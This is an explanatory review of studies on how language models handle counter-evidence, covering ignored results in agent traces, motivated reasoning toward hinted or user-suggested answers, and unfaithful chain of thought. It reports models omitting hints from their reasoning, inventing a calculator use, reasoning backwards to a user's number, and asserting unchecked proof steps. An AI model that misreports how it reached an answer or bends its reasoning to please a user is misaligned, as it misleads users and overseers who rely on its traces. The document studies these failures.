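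The most striking results are from GPT-5-mini, which labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the claim but gave the right revised answer after only 20.3% of them. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern "know-but-don't-output". However, "unknown" also counts as a wrong answer, even though it is defensible in some of these cases. For example, an object that is an exception to the rule about cubic objects might be heavy for another reason.

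Two other results suggest that GPT-5-mini was not simply sticking to "yes". In conversations where the right answer changed between start and finish, it ended on its initial answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. On the inheritance tasks, where a defeating fact denies the property outright, it answered correctly after 99.7% of such facts.

The order of the questions also matters, because a label given after the answer shows only what a model can work out once it has answered. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models, Gemma-4-31B labelled 26.4% of defeating facts as weakening, down from 97.0%, and Qwen3-32B without thinking labelled 41.4%, down from 80.3%. Much of the apparent knowledge therefore depended on answering the main question first. GPT-5-mini was not among the six models, so its 95.4% might also fall if the order were reversed.

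After the reversal, the bias gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five models. One of them, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, showed no gap on default rules in the original order but a gap of 0.259 in the new order.

Thinking mode had the largest effect. Turning it on for Qwen3-32B cut the gap from 0.670 to 0.008. About a seventh of that drop came from lower accuracy after supporting facts, and the rest from better revision. The models were prompted to output only the answer word, so a model without a thinking mode could not reason in writing. The study tested only one other model that reasons before answering, GPT-5-mini, and it still had a large gap.

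### Results that scientific agents leave unused

DeReLab prompts a model to reconsider after every fact, but an agent doing research has to recognise for itself that a result bears on its hypothesis. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran such agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. In others the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for example about which ions were in a solution or how a hidden circuit was laid out.

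To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of the traces into diagrams. The model labeled steps with types such as hypothesis, test, evidence, and judgment about evidence. It then drew links between them, such as from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts, or from a hypothesis to the version that replaces it. The researchers searched the diagrams for set patterns. They counted a piece of evidence with no link to any later step as evidence non-uptake, meaning the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it.

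In 68% of traces, the agent did not use evidence it had. In 71%, it never updated a hypothesis, and in 26% it revised one because evidence refuted it.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly noticed evidence against its answer but set it aside. It had to identify a compound from measurements that included its proton NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position in a molecule. It suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated that compound's spectrum, which had six hydrogens for a signal where the real sample had three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors. Simulations do misplace signals, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure, so that kind of error does not explain the mismatch.

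The overall rates are harder to interpret because evidence non-uptake covers any unused result, whether or not it counts against the agent's hypothesis. In another trace, the agent obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without consulting the list. The agent wasted good evidence, but it did not refuse to accept a contradiction. The pattern closest to ignoring counter-evidence, a contradiction that leads to no revision or alternative hypothesis, appeared in 8% to 24% of traces, depending on the model.

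The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis, so it does not mean that agents ignored three quarters of refutations. Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to update it.

A trace counts toward the non-uptake rate if it leaves even one result unused, so longer investigations are more likely to count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the most tool calls and had the highest non-uptake rate, at 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. But it also revised a hypothesis after a refutation most often, in 41% of traces, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

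The annotation method probably raises the non-uptake rate further. Ríos-García and colleagues told the annotating model to omit any link it was unsure of. The model also read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could miss the agent's use of a result much later in the trace. Three experts reviewed 25 of the 626 annotated traces and agreed with 95.7% of the annotations they checked. But reviewers can confirm an existing link more easily than they can notice a missing one, and the non-uptake rate depends on missing links.

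An agent whose trace contains no written update may still have lowered its confidence in a hypothesis. Such changes would be easier to see if the agent had to keep an explicit record of its beliefs. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are no longer the strongest models, so current agents may behave differently.

### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

A more direct way to test whether an answer depends on the evidence is to change the evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with newer models and 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. Each question came with data files that the agent analysed by writing code. The researchers made three altered versions of the data for each question:

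- *Harmless:* they shuffled the order of cells and genes and changed some labels, leaving the evidence intact.
- *Withdrawn:* they removed the evidence for the right answer.
- *Reversed:* they edited the data to support a different option.

They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance, so they knew which answer each version supported.

One question was which of four genes identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in a study of the human hamstring tendon. The answer was PECAM1. In the withdrawn version, the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data. In the reversed version, they swapped its values with those of PAX7, another option. After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

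The last column of the table below shows what Zhang and Li call evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent got credit only if it answered correctly from the original data, changed its answer or reported the problem when Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, and followed the evidence when they reversed it.

| Model | Right with data | Right without data | Reported withdrawn evidence | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
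|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |

Harmless edits changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li counted only explicit reports, every model's figure fell to between 17% and 28%.

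Even when the three Claude models wrote that the withdrawn data could not settle the question, they gave the original answer 84% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the question format required them to choose an option. A famous marker gene is a sensible guess if the data rule out the other three options.

Zhang and Li therefore repeated the test with an extra option stating that the data were insufficient. The Claude models chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. With this option, the share of credit they earned for the original answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. So in many of the earlier runs, the agent had probably detected that the evidence was missing but had no way to indicate this in its answer.

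Reversed evidence is a harder test, because the data do support an answer. The Claude models gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original one in 30%. Keeping the original answer can also be reasonable. Suppose an agent is 99% sure, before it opens the file, that PECAM1 is the right marker. Suppose also that the data would point to PAX7 with 90% probability if PAX7 is the marker, and with 2% probability, through a labelling error, if PECAM1 is. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of PECAM1 fall from 99:1 to 2.2:1 (99 × 0.02/0.90). PECAM1 is still the better answer, but the agent's confidence should drop from 99% to 69%.

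Some agents distrusted data that looked implausible. When the researchers moved the activity of the gene RHO from rods to cones, the two main types of light-sensitive cell, Sonnet 5 wrote that the RHO data looked mislabelled and said it was answering from known biology. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, although only 13% claimed that the data fully supported it. Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only 67% of the time, so distrust of implausible data can't explain all of the resistance.

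Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes to test whether the agents could read the reversed data at all. For the Claude models, accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%, about chance level, while accuracy with the original data barely changed. These models then followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

So they could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes had kept many of them from acting on it. The experiment does not show that they relied on this knowledge too much, because the codes also removed a good reason to suspect a labelling error.

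Ordinary scoring hides the problem. The benchmark's own score and two language-model judges all relied on the original answer key, and under each, an agent that followed the reversed data had only about a 10% chance of scoring higher than one that ignored it. After Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key was not enough, the chance rose to 83% for one judge and 73% for the other.

### When a model's own reasoning is out of date

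A model's prior belief can also come from a trace it wrote earlier. For example, an agent might read a document, reason about it and store the trace, and then someone corrects the document. When the agent later answers, its stored reasoning conflicts with the corrected document.

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, created conflicts between traces and evidence by editing the passages that answered a set of questions. One edit changed the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. A model wrote a trace from one version of a passage, and the researchers then used two methods to get an answer while showing it the other version. In a *continuation*, they inserted the old trace into the model's thinking after the new passage, and the model answered immediately. In a *separate call*, they sent a fresh request with the question, the old trace and then the new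 passage, with thinking switched off.

In continuations, every model tested repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts. With separate calls, gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage in 78.0% of conflicts on one set of questions, compared with 24.0% in continuations. Across three models and two sets of questions, separate calls raised this rate by 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points.

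The models still used the trace in both setups. When the trace and the passage agreed, removing the trace reduced accuracy by similar amounts. Deleting a trace and checking whether the answer gets worse therefore can't show whether the model would follow that trace over a conflicting passage. In two of the three models, most of the difference between the setups came from the order of the text. The passage came last in a separate call, but before the trace in a continuation.

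The answers depended heavily on the last line of the trace. For two Qwen3 models, supplying only that line gave accuracy within 2 percentage points of supplying the whole trace. When continuing a trace, the model seems mostly to repeat the conclusion in its last line. Instructing the model to verify the trace did not fix this, but letting it reason again did in most conflicts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a model does when it has no chance to reconsider than of whether it would revise its view while reasoning.

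### Reasoning and the weight of evidence

Whether a model should give up a belief depends on how much evidence supports it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this with simulated coins of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, an ideal reasoner that has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss this probability of heads:

P(heads) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

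Under Laplace's rule, which adds one head and one tail to the observed counts, one head in two tosses and 32 heads in 64 both give a 50% chance of heads. The second prediction has more weight because it rests on more tosses. If 16 more tosses produce only four heads, the first prediction drops to 6/20, or 30%, but the second drops only to 37/82, or 45%.

The researchers express a belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth. They vary the share of heads in the old and new tosses, measure how strongly each share affects the model's final prediction, and calculate:

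weight = number of new tosses × (effect of old share / effect of new share)

If there are 16 new tosses and the old share has four times the effect of the new one, the weight is 64, which is correct for a belief based on 64 tosses. A lower weight means the model revises the belief too much, and a higher one means it revises the belief too little.

Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters were tested without written reasoning. When the models saw all 64 old coin tosses written out, their beliefs had weights between 20 and 53. These weights were too low for 64 tosses, so the models changed their minds too quickly, which is the opposite of entrenchment. When the models saw only a summary of the counts, such as "48 heads and 16 tails", the weights ranged from 9 to 151, so some beliefs were far too weak and others far too firm. The largest models did no better than the smallest.

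Written reasoning removed most of the error. Three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they had seen the full record or the summary. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full record.

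These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning mainly serves to defend an existing belief. They are consistent with Qwen3-32B's near-zero bias gap on default rules in thinking mode, and with the corrections that models made when they could reason again about an outdated trace. In all three cases, the model had explicit evidence and a clear rule for using it.

Coin tosses are an especially easy case because two totals contain all the relevant evidence, and the model only has to count correctly. When it miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. An agent comparing a simulated spectrum with a measured one has no such totals and must judge how much a mismatch matters. This allowed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to dismiss the hydrogen count as a simulation error.

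## Motivated reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed the hydrogen count that contradicted its early guess of an isopropyl ester, and kept that answer even though nothing in the task made it more attractive than any other. In other cases, something besides the evidence favours one conclusion, such as a user who hopes to hear it or a reward for reaching it.

In motivated reasoning, the reasoner has a desired outcome in mind and works towards it, for example by emphasizing reasons for it and playing down reasons against it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) takes this definition from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. For a language model, a conclusion is "wanted" if something other than evidence for it, such as an incentive, makes the model more likely to argue for it. The natural test is to change the incentive while keeping the evidence the same.

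Confirmation bias differs because it starts from a belief. Unfaithfulness is a different kind of fault, a mismatch between the causes a trace reports and the causes that produced the answer. The houseplant chatbot could show each of the three:

- *Confirmation bias:* it considers drought the likeliest cause and looks only for signs of drought, though it has no incentive to reach that answer.
- *Motivated reasoning:* it considers overwatering more likely, but the owner has said they would hate to learn that they drowned the plant. It lists signs of drought and explains away the wet soil.
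- *Unfaithfulness:* the owner's photo is called "thirsty-plant.jpg". The chatbot takes its answer from the file name, and its trace credits the dry leaf tips.

The second trace would also be unfaithful if it never mentioned the owner's feelings. If it contained the line "The owner doesn't want to hear about overwatering, so I'll make the case for drought and leave out the soil," it would be motivated but faithful, because it would give the real reason the reasoning is one-sided.

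*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) similarly notes that post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already settled, can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. The two occurred under different conditions in Wan and colleagues' experiments. Traces that left the model's direct reply unchanged occurred mostly where its belief was strong, while unfaithfulness on its own was more likely where the belief was weak.

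### Hints, opinions and rewards

Researchers often supply the wanted answer as a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". They ask a question with and without the hint, then compare the answers and the reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with the foundational demonstration on modern language models. Text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned the text.

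Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on two reasoning models, using some correct hints and some deliberately wrong ones. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Compared with their rates on the easier MMLU questions, Claude's rate on GPQA was 44% lower and R1's was 32% lower.

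These percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young (2026) applied three methods to 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models: a search for set phrases, the same search combined with a language model, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Young concludes that a single percentage does not measure an objective property of a model. Acknowledgement rates also depend on the kind of hint. When Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that can derive the hinted answer itself can more easily justify it without mentioning the hint.

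The rest of a trace can still be true when it leaves out a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace has to compress a large computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete without being unfaithful. On multi-step questions, many of the traces that left out hints were faithful according to other tests, including more than half of them in some models.

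Following a hint can also be good reasoning. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance and splits the rest equally among B, C and D. A professor who is right 80% of the time, and otherwise names a wrong option at random, says B. By Bayes' rule, B now has a 65% chance and A 24%, so the model should switch. The reasoning is faulty if the model then presents B in its chain of thought as following from the subject matter alone, using reasons it would have rejected without the professor's answer.

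A user's opinion is evidence, but it can also give the model an incentive to agree if training has rewarded it for pleasing people. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and agreeing with the user earns half a point. The model gives the user's answer a 30% chance of being right and its own a 70% chance. Agreeing earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points on average, and disagreeing earns 0.7. Training on this reward would favour agreement, along with any reasoning that makes agreement more likely. Howe and Carroll found that rewards that conflict with a model's later instructions can lead to motivated reasoning in its chain of thought.

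### Asking the same question both ways round

Experiments with planted hints don't show whether models rationalize when nobody suggests an answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of opposite questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern, and answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrote that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered no.

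Either argument might seem reasonable on its own, but the model dropped the first one when it would have led to "yes". It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126.

The full test used 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
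2. Across similar questions, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it did worse on had a correct answer that went against this leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rates were 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens.

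The lowest rates need careful interpretation because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs, or roughly 97, are still ambiguous after filtering. That is far more than the 18 or so they flagged for DeepSeek R1. Refusals also lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate. With the 1,024-token budget, the model gave at least one "unknown" response on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% when it could use 64,000 tokens. The larger budget led to slightly more unfaithful pairs, and on some questions the model invented reasons for an answer it had previously declined to give.

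The pattern might also come from memory rather than motivation, because different wording can lead a model to recall different facts. A model that recalls one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second will contradict itself without favouring either answer. For the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs involved changed facts but no change of argument, so differences in recall might explain some of them. In a median of 18%, the model switched arguments without stating inconsistent facts, which recall can't explain.

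The "wanted" answer in these experiments is only the yes or no that a model leans towards on a type of question, and this leaning resembles a habit more than a goal. Training to please people does not fully explain it, since Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, had a higher rate (3.25%) than the instruction-trained Llama 3.3 70B (2.09%).

Arcuschin and colleagues also found rationalization in mathematics. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in non-thinking mode, for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive integer solutions. The model found a solution for n = 1 and tried one combination for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, although it had examined almost nothing. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new chat,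 the model judged it obviously invalid.

That solution would receive full reward in training that rewards correct final answers, so Arcuschin and colleagues expect such shortcuts to continue unless training changes. But this kind of reward can't be the only cause, because the shortcuts also appeared in models without such training, and the three reasoning models in the study used them less often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

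### Working backwards from a suggested result

Inconsistent answers suggest that a model has fitted its reasons to a conclusion, but they don't show how the model computed its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers followed part of that computation using an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside the network contribute to one another and to the next word. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can match to a concept, such as "divide by 5".

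Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had got 4 by hand. The graph showed the model combining the user's 4 with the upcoming multiplication by 5 to get 0.8, which it then gave in its trace as the cosine. If the number is in radians, the true value is about 0.76.

To test the graph, the researchers then suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested result, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. On the square root of 0.64, a problem the model could solve, the model correctly found that the square root of 64 is 8 whatever the user suggested.

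In a third case, the model was given the hard cosine without a suggested result. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. This reasoning was unfaithful but not motivated, because the model misreported where its number came from without having a particular number to reach.

The cosine problem is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers could see the model use the wanted result in its calculation and could change the output by removing that result. It shows that a model can reason backwards, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose only a few prompts. Attribution graphs also capture only a fraction of a model's computation, and this one did not show why the model used the user's answer.

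### Probing for motivated reasoning before and after the trace

Probes are less detailed than attribution graphs, but researchers can run them on thousands of questions. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B (with thinking mode on), with questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they recorded the model's answer without a hint, then hinted at each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a tag labeling that option as correct.

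They sorted the responses by comparing the two answers. Suppose a model answers A without a hint:

| Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | Motivated |
| B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | Aligned |

The earlier reply attributed to the model was the most effective hint, and the tag was the least effective. Models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and switched much more readily on everyday knowledge questions, where several options are easier to argue for.

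Mirtaheri and Belkin then removed traces that mentioned the hint and trained probes to recognise the motivated cases among the rest. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning distinguished motivated cases from the other two categories with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. On the harder task of telling motivated cases from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by less for Llama.

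A probe could predict motivated reasoning early without detecting a plan to rationalize. It could separate motivated from aligned cases just by detecting whether the model already favours the hinted option. It could separate motivated from resistant cases by detecting how unsure the model is, since a weak preference is easier to overturn. The label "motivated" also covers cases where the model switched because an expert's opinion is good evidence. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not yet know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features help cause the behaviour.

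### A planned rationalization or a bias that builds up

Two main accounts explain how a hint leads to a one-sided trace. In the first, the model settles on the hinted answer and then writes a justification for it. In the second, the hint makes each sentence supporting that answer slightly more likely, and together these sentences lead the model to it.

Several findings support the first account. Models can plan what they write. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Cox and colleagues could predict a model's answers from its activations before it began reasoning. The cosine example also fits this account, since the model used the final result to choose an intermediate one.

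Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, provide the main evidence for the second. They gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and counted how often it gave the hinted answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

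The hinted answer usually became more common gradually from sentence to sentence. The copied text was plausible enough that the model did not immediately backtrack, even without the hint. The hint also seemed to reduce self-correction, since the word "wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* illustrates how slightly a hint might need to affect each sentence to change a model's answer. Suppose a sentence supporting some answer has a 5% chance of appearing without a hint and a 10% chance with one. If a trace has 20 sentences and the model picks that answer when at least three support it, the model picks it about 8% of the time without the hint and 32% with it, though no single sentence would look out of place. The authors say they have not systematically tested whether hints change word probabilities by such small amounts, and the direct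 evidence is for whole sentences.

The hinted model could have chosen its answer before writing and still produced a gradual rise, because an argument for a fixed conclusion can present its points one at a time. The answers from Macar and colleagues' unhinted model show how much support the text has built up, but not what the hinted model had settled on when it wrote that text. Forcing an answer after every sentence with the hint still in place would be more informative. If the model gave the hinted answer from the first sentence, the decision came before the argument, but if it gave that answer more often only as the text grew, the argument helped produce the decision.

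Mirtaheri and Belkin's results fall between the two accounts. An AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 means that the model's state before the trace only partly predicts the outcome. They also trained probes to read which option the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU, for example, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the trace and 95% at the end, but in the middle its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. This looks more like a model returning to the hint than one influenced by it throughout. But the model can attend to the hint in the prompt at any point, so the hint could influence the middle of the trace even where a probe can't read it.

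The balance probably varies with the task. The cosine problem requires a specific number, so the model has to work backwards to reach the suggested result. A question with many loosely relevant facts gives a small bias more chances to build up.

### Repeating experiments on people

Kunda distinguished directional goals, which aim at a particular conclusion, from accuracy goals, which aim at a correct one. Psychologists can encourage either. In one experiment on American voters' views of an energy law, researchers told some participants they would have to justify their party affiliation and told others they would have to justify their opinion of the law. Only the first instruction moved people towards their party's position.

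In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave this experiment and three other political ones to ten models. Most of the models' answers were bare numbers, such as a rating of support from 1 to 7. For each experiment, the researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how people and the model ranked the conditions by average rating. Tau is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

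No model's results had a strong positive correlation with people's in any of the four experiments. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy law experiment, so it ordered roughly three quarters of the pairs of conditions as people did. The same model's correlation was −0.26 in another experiment. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be compared with people in all four.

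This is evidence against using models as stand-ins for people in such surveys. It is weaker evidence about whether models engage in motivated reasoning. A model without a party has no affiliation to defend, so an instruction that gives a voter a directional goal may not give a model one. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which models showed something like motivated reasoning after researchers assigned them a political identity or a professional role. In one of their own experiments, they gave some models demographic profiles, but the results still did not match the human ones. They also asked some models to explain their ratings but did not analyse the explanations, where one-sided reasoning would be easiest to see.

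## Prompts and procedures that make a model consider the other side

Some methods used to make language models' reasoning less one-sided began in psychology, as ways to do the same for people. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting participants to consider the opposite of what they believed, either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite more noticeable, reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A likely reason is that an instruction to be fair doesn't tell people what to do differently.

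In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked participants to explain how one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event might come about, then judge what was likely to happen. Explaining a second outcome reduced bias even when it was not the opposite of the first, though the effect depended on how plausible the second outcome was. The exercise seems to have worked by leading people to think of further outcomes they had not been asked to explain.

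The method can also backfire. Hirt and Markman review studies in which people who explained a hypothetical outcome came to see it as more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. *When debiasing backfires* describes experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once you know it. Participants who listed two ways an event could have turned out differently showed no significant bias, but listing ten made the bias worse, presumably because people found it hard to think of that many.

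With a language model, such a method could improve the search by bringing up considerations the model would have missed, or improve the weighing by giving them the right influence on the answer. It could also just add text that changes nothing. And objections that do have an influence can displace correct answers. If a is the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong ones that the method fixes, and s the share of right ones that it spoils, then:

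change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s

The method helps a model that is right 60% of the time only if f is more than 1.5 times s, and one that is right 90% of the time only if f is more than nine times s. The same prompt could therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one.

### Asking for objections

The simplest method is to ask a follow-up question. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) put the title question to ChatGPT-4o after three of its answers. In the first, the model had matched words such as "home" and "wedding" with Sara and words such as "salary" and "office" with John. When asked the question, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes. In the second, it had answered a medical question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that does not exist. When asked the question, it said that the disorder appeared to be fictional.

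The third answer was about the "too much choice" effect, in which people choose less readily, or are less satisfied, when they have more options. ChatGPT first explained the effect and the evidence for it, but left out a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of virtually zero. In the follow-up, it mentioned the controversy.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with consistent results, and found similar behaviour in three other models. The examples show that the prompt can lead a model to retrieve counter-evidence it left out at first. But Hills did not measure accuracy over a large set of questions, or check how often the prompt makes a model doubt a correct answer.

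That second measurement matters because a model may produce objections to almost anything. Suppose its answer has an 80% chance of being right, and it finds a convincing objection to 90% of its wrong answers and 85% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, finding such an objection should lower the probability that the answer is right only from 80% to 79%. If the model gave up its answer every time it found one, 79% of the answers it abandoned would be correct.

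Hills cites an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig that avoids this problem. People considered why their first answer to a factual question might be wrong, then gave a second answer. Combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as combining the first with an ordinary second guess. The combined answer still included the first one, which limited the harm a bad objection could do.

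Prompts of this kind have had mixed results in models. Jhaveri and colleagues' counterexample prompts helped reasoning models find hidden number rules, and Xiao and Yu's instruction to seek disconfirming evidence helped most of the search agents that a wrong suggestion had misled. But the critical-thinking prompt tested by He and colleagues barely reduced belief entrenchment. This may be because the models in the first two studies could follow the instruction by running a new test or opening another document, while those in the third could only write more.

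### An argument for every answer

A model that picks its own objections may choose weak ones. In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) instead had models write one argument for and one against every possible answer, then rank the arguments and choose an answer. In a second version, they asked the model what would have to be true for each answer to be correct, and which set of assumptions was most plausible.

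They report that their method beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting in 47 of the 81 combinations of nine models and nine datasets. That count includes every combination where at least one of its two versions won. Arguing both sides won in 42 combinations and the version with assumptions won in 38, so each version alone beat chain-of-thought only about half the time.

Results vary widely between tasks, which the average does not show. The table shows how four of the models did with chain-of-thought and with arguing both sides. CommonSenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and IBM-30K tests whether a model can tell good arguments from bad ones.

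| Model | CommonSenseQA, chain-of-thought | CommonSenseQA, both sides | IBM-30K, chain-of-thought | IBM-30K, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 41.9% | 39.8% | 50.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 69.1% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.4% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.3% | 75.3% | 64.5% | 76.1% |

All four models improved at judging arguments, a task close to writing the case for and against, but got worse at everyday questions, where the forced arguments displaced more right answers than they corrected. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that a capable model that could already have answered correctly may be misled by the case it writes for a wrong answer. People similarly tend to find an outcome more likely after explaining it. The suggestion also fits the formula above, although Llama 3 8B lost more accuracy than the stronger 70B model.

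### Giving each answer a defender and a critic

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, added a debate to the arguments. Their method has three steps:

1. For each possible answer, a copy of the model explains why that answer is correct, whether or not it is.
2. A critic tries to persuade that copy that its answer is wrong, and the copy defends it.
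3. A judge, also a language model, reads all the exchanges and picks an answer.

The experiment with GPT-3.5 compared this method with chain-of-thought and with a vote among seven separate samples. Each dataset had 300 questions. The last row gives the results without the second step, when the judge saw only the opening arguments.

| Method | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 78.3% | 74.7% |
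| Vote among seven samples | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| Full method | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Full method without the exchanges | 76.3% | 75.0% |

Arguing for every answer worked no better than ordinary reasoning unless a critic then challenged the arguments. One-sided arguments can sound equally good for right and wrong answers, and criticism can help the judge tell them apart. But the full method beat the vote by only six questions on each dataset, which could be chance.

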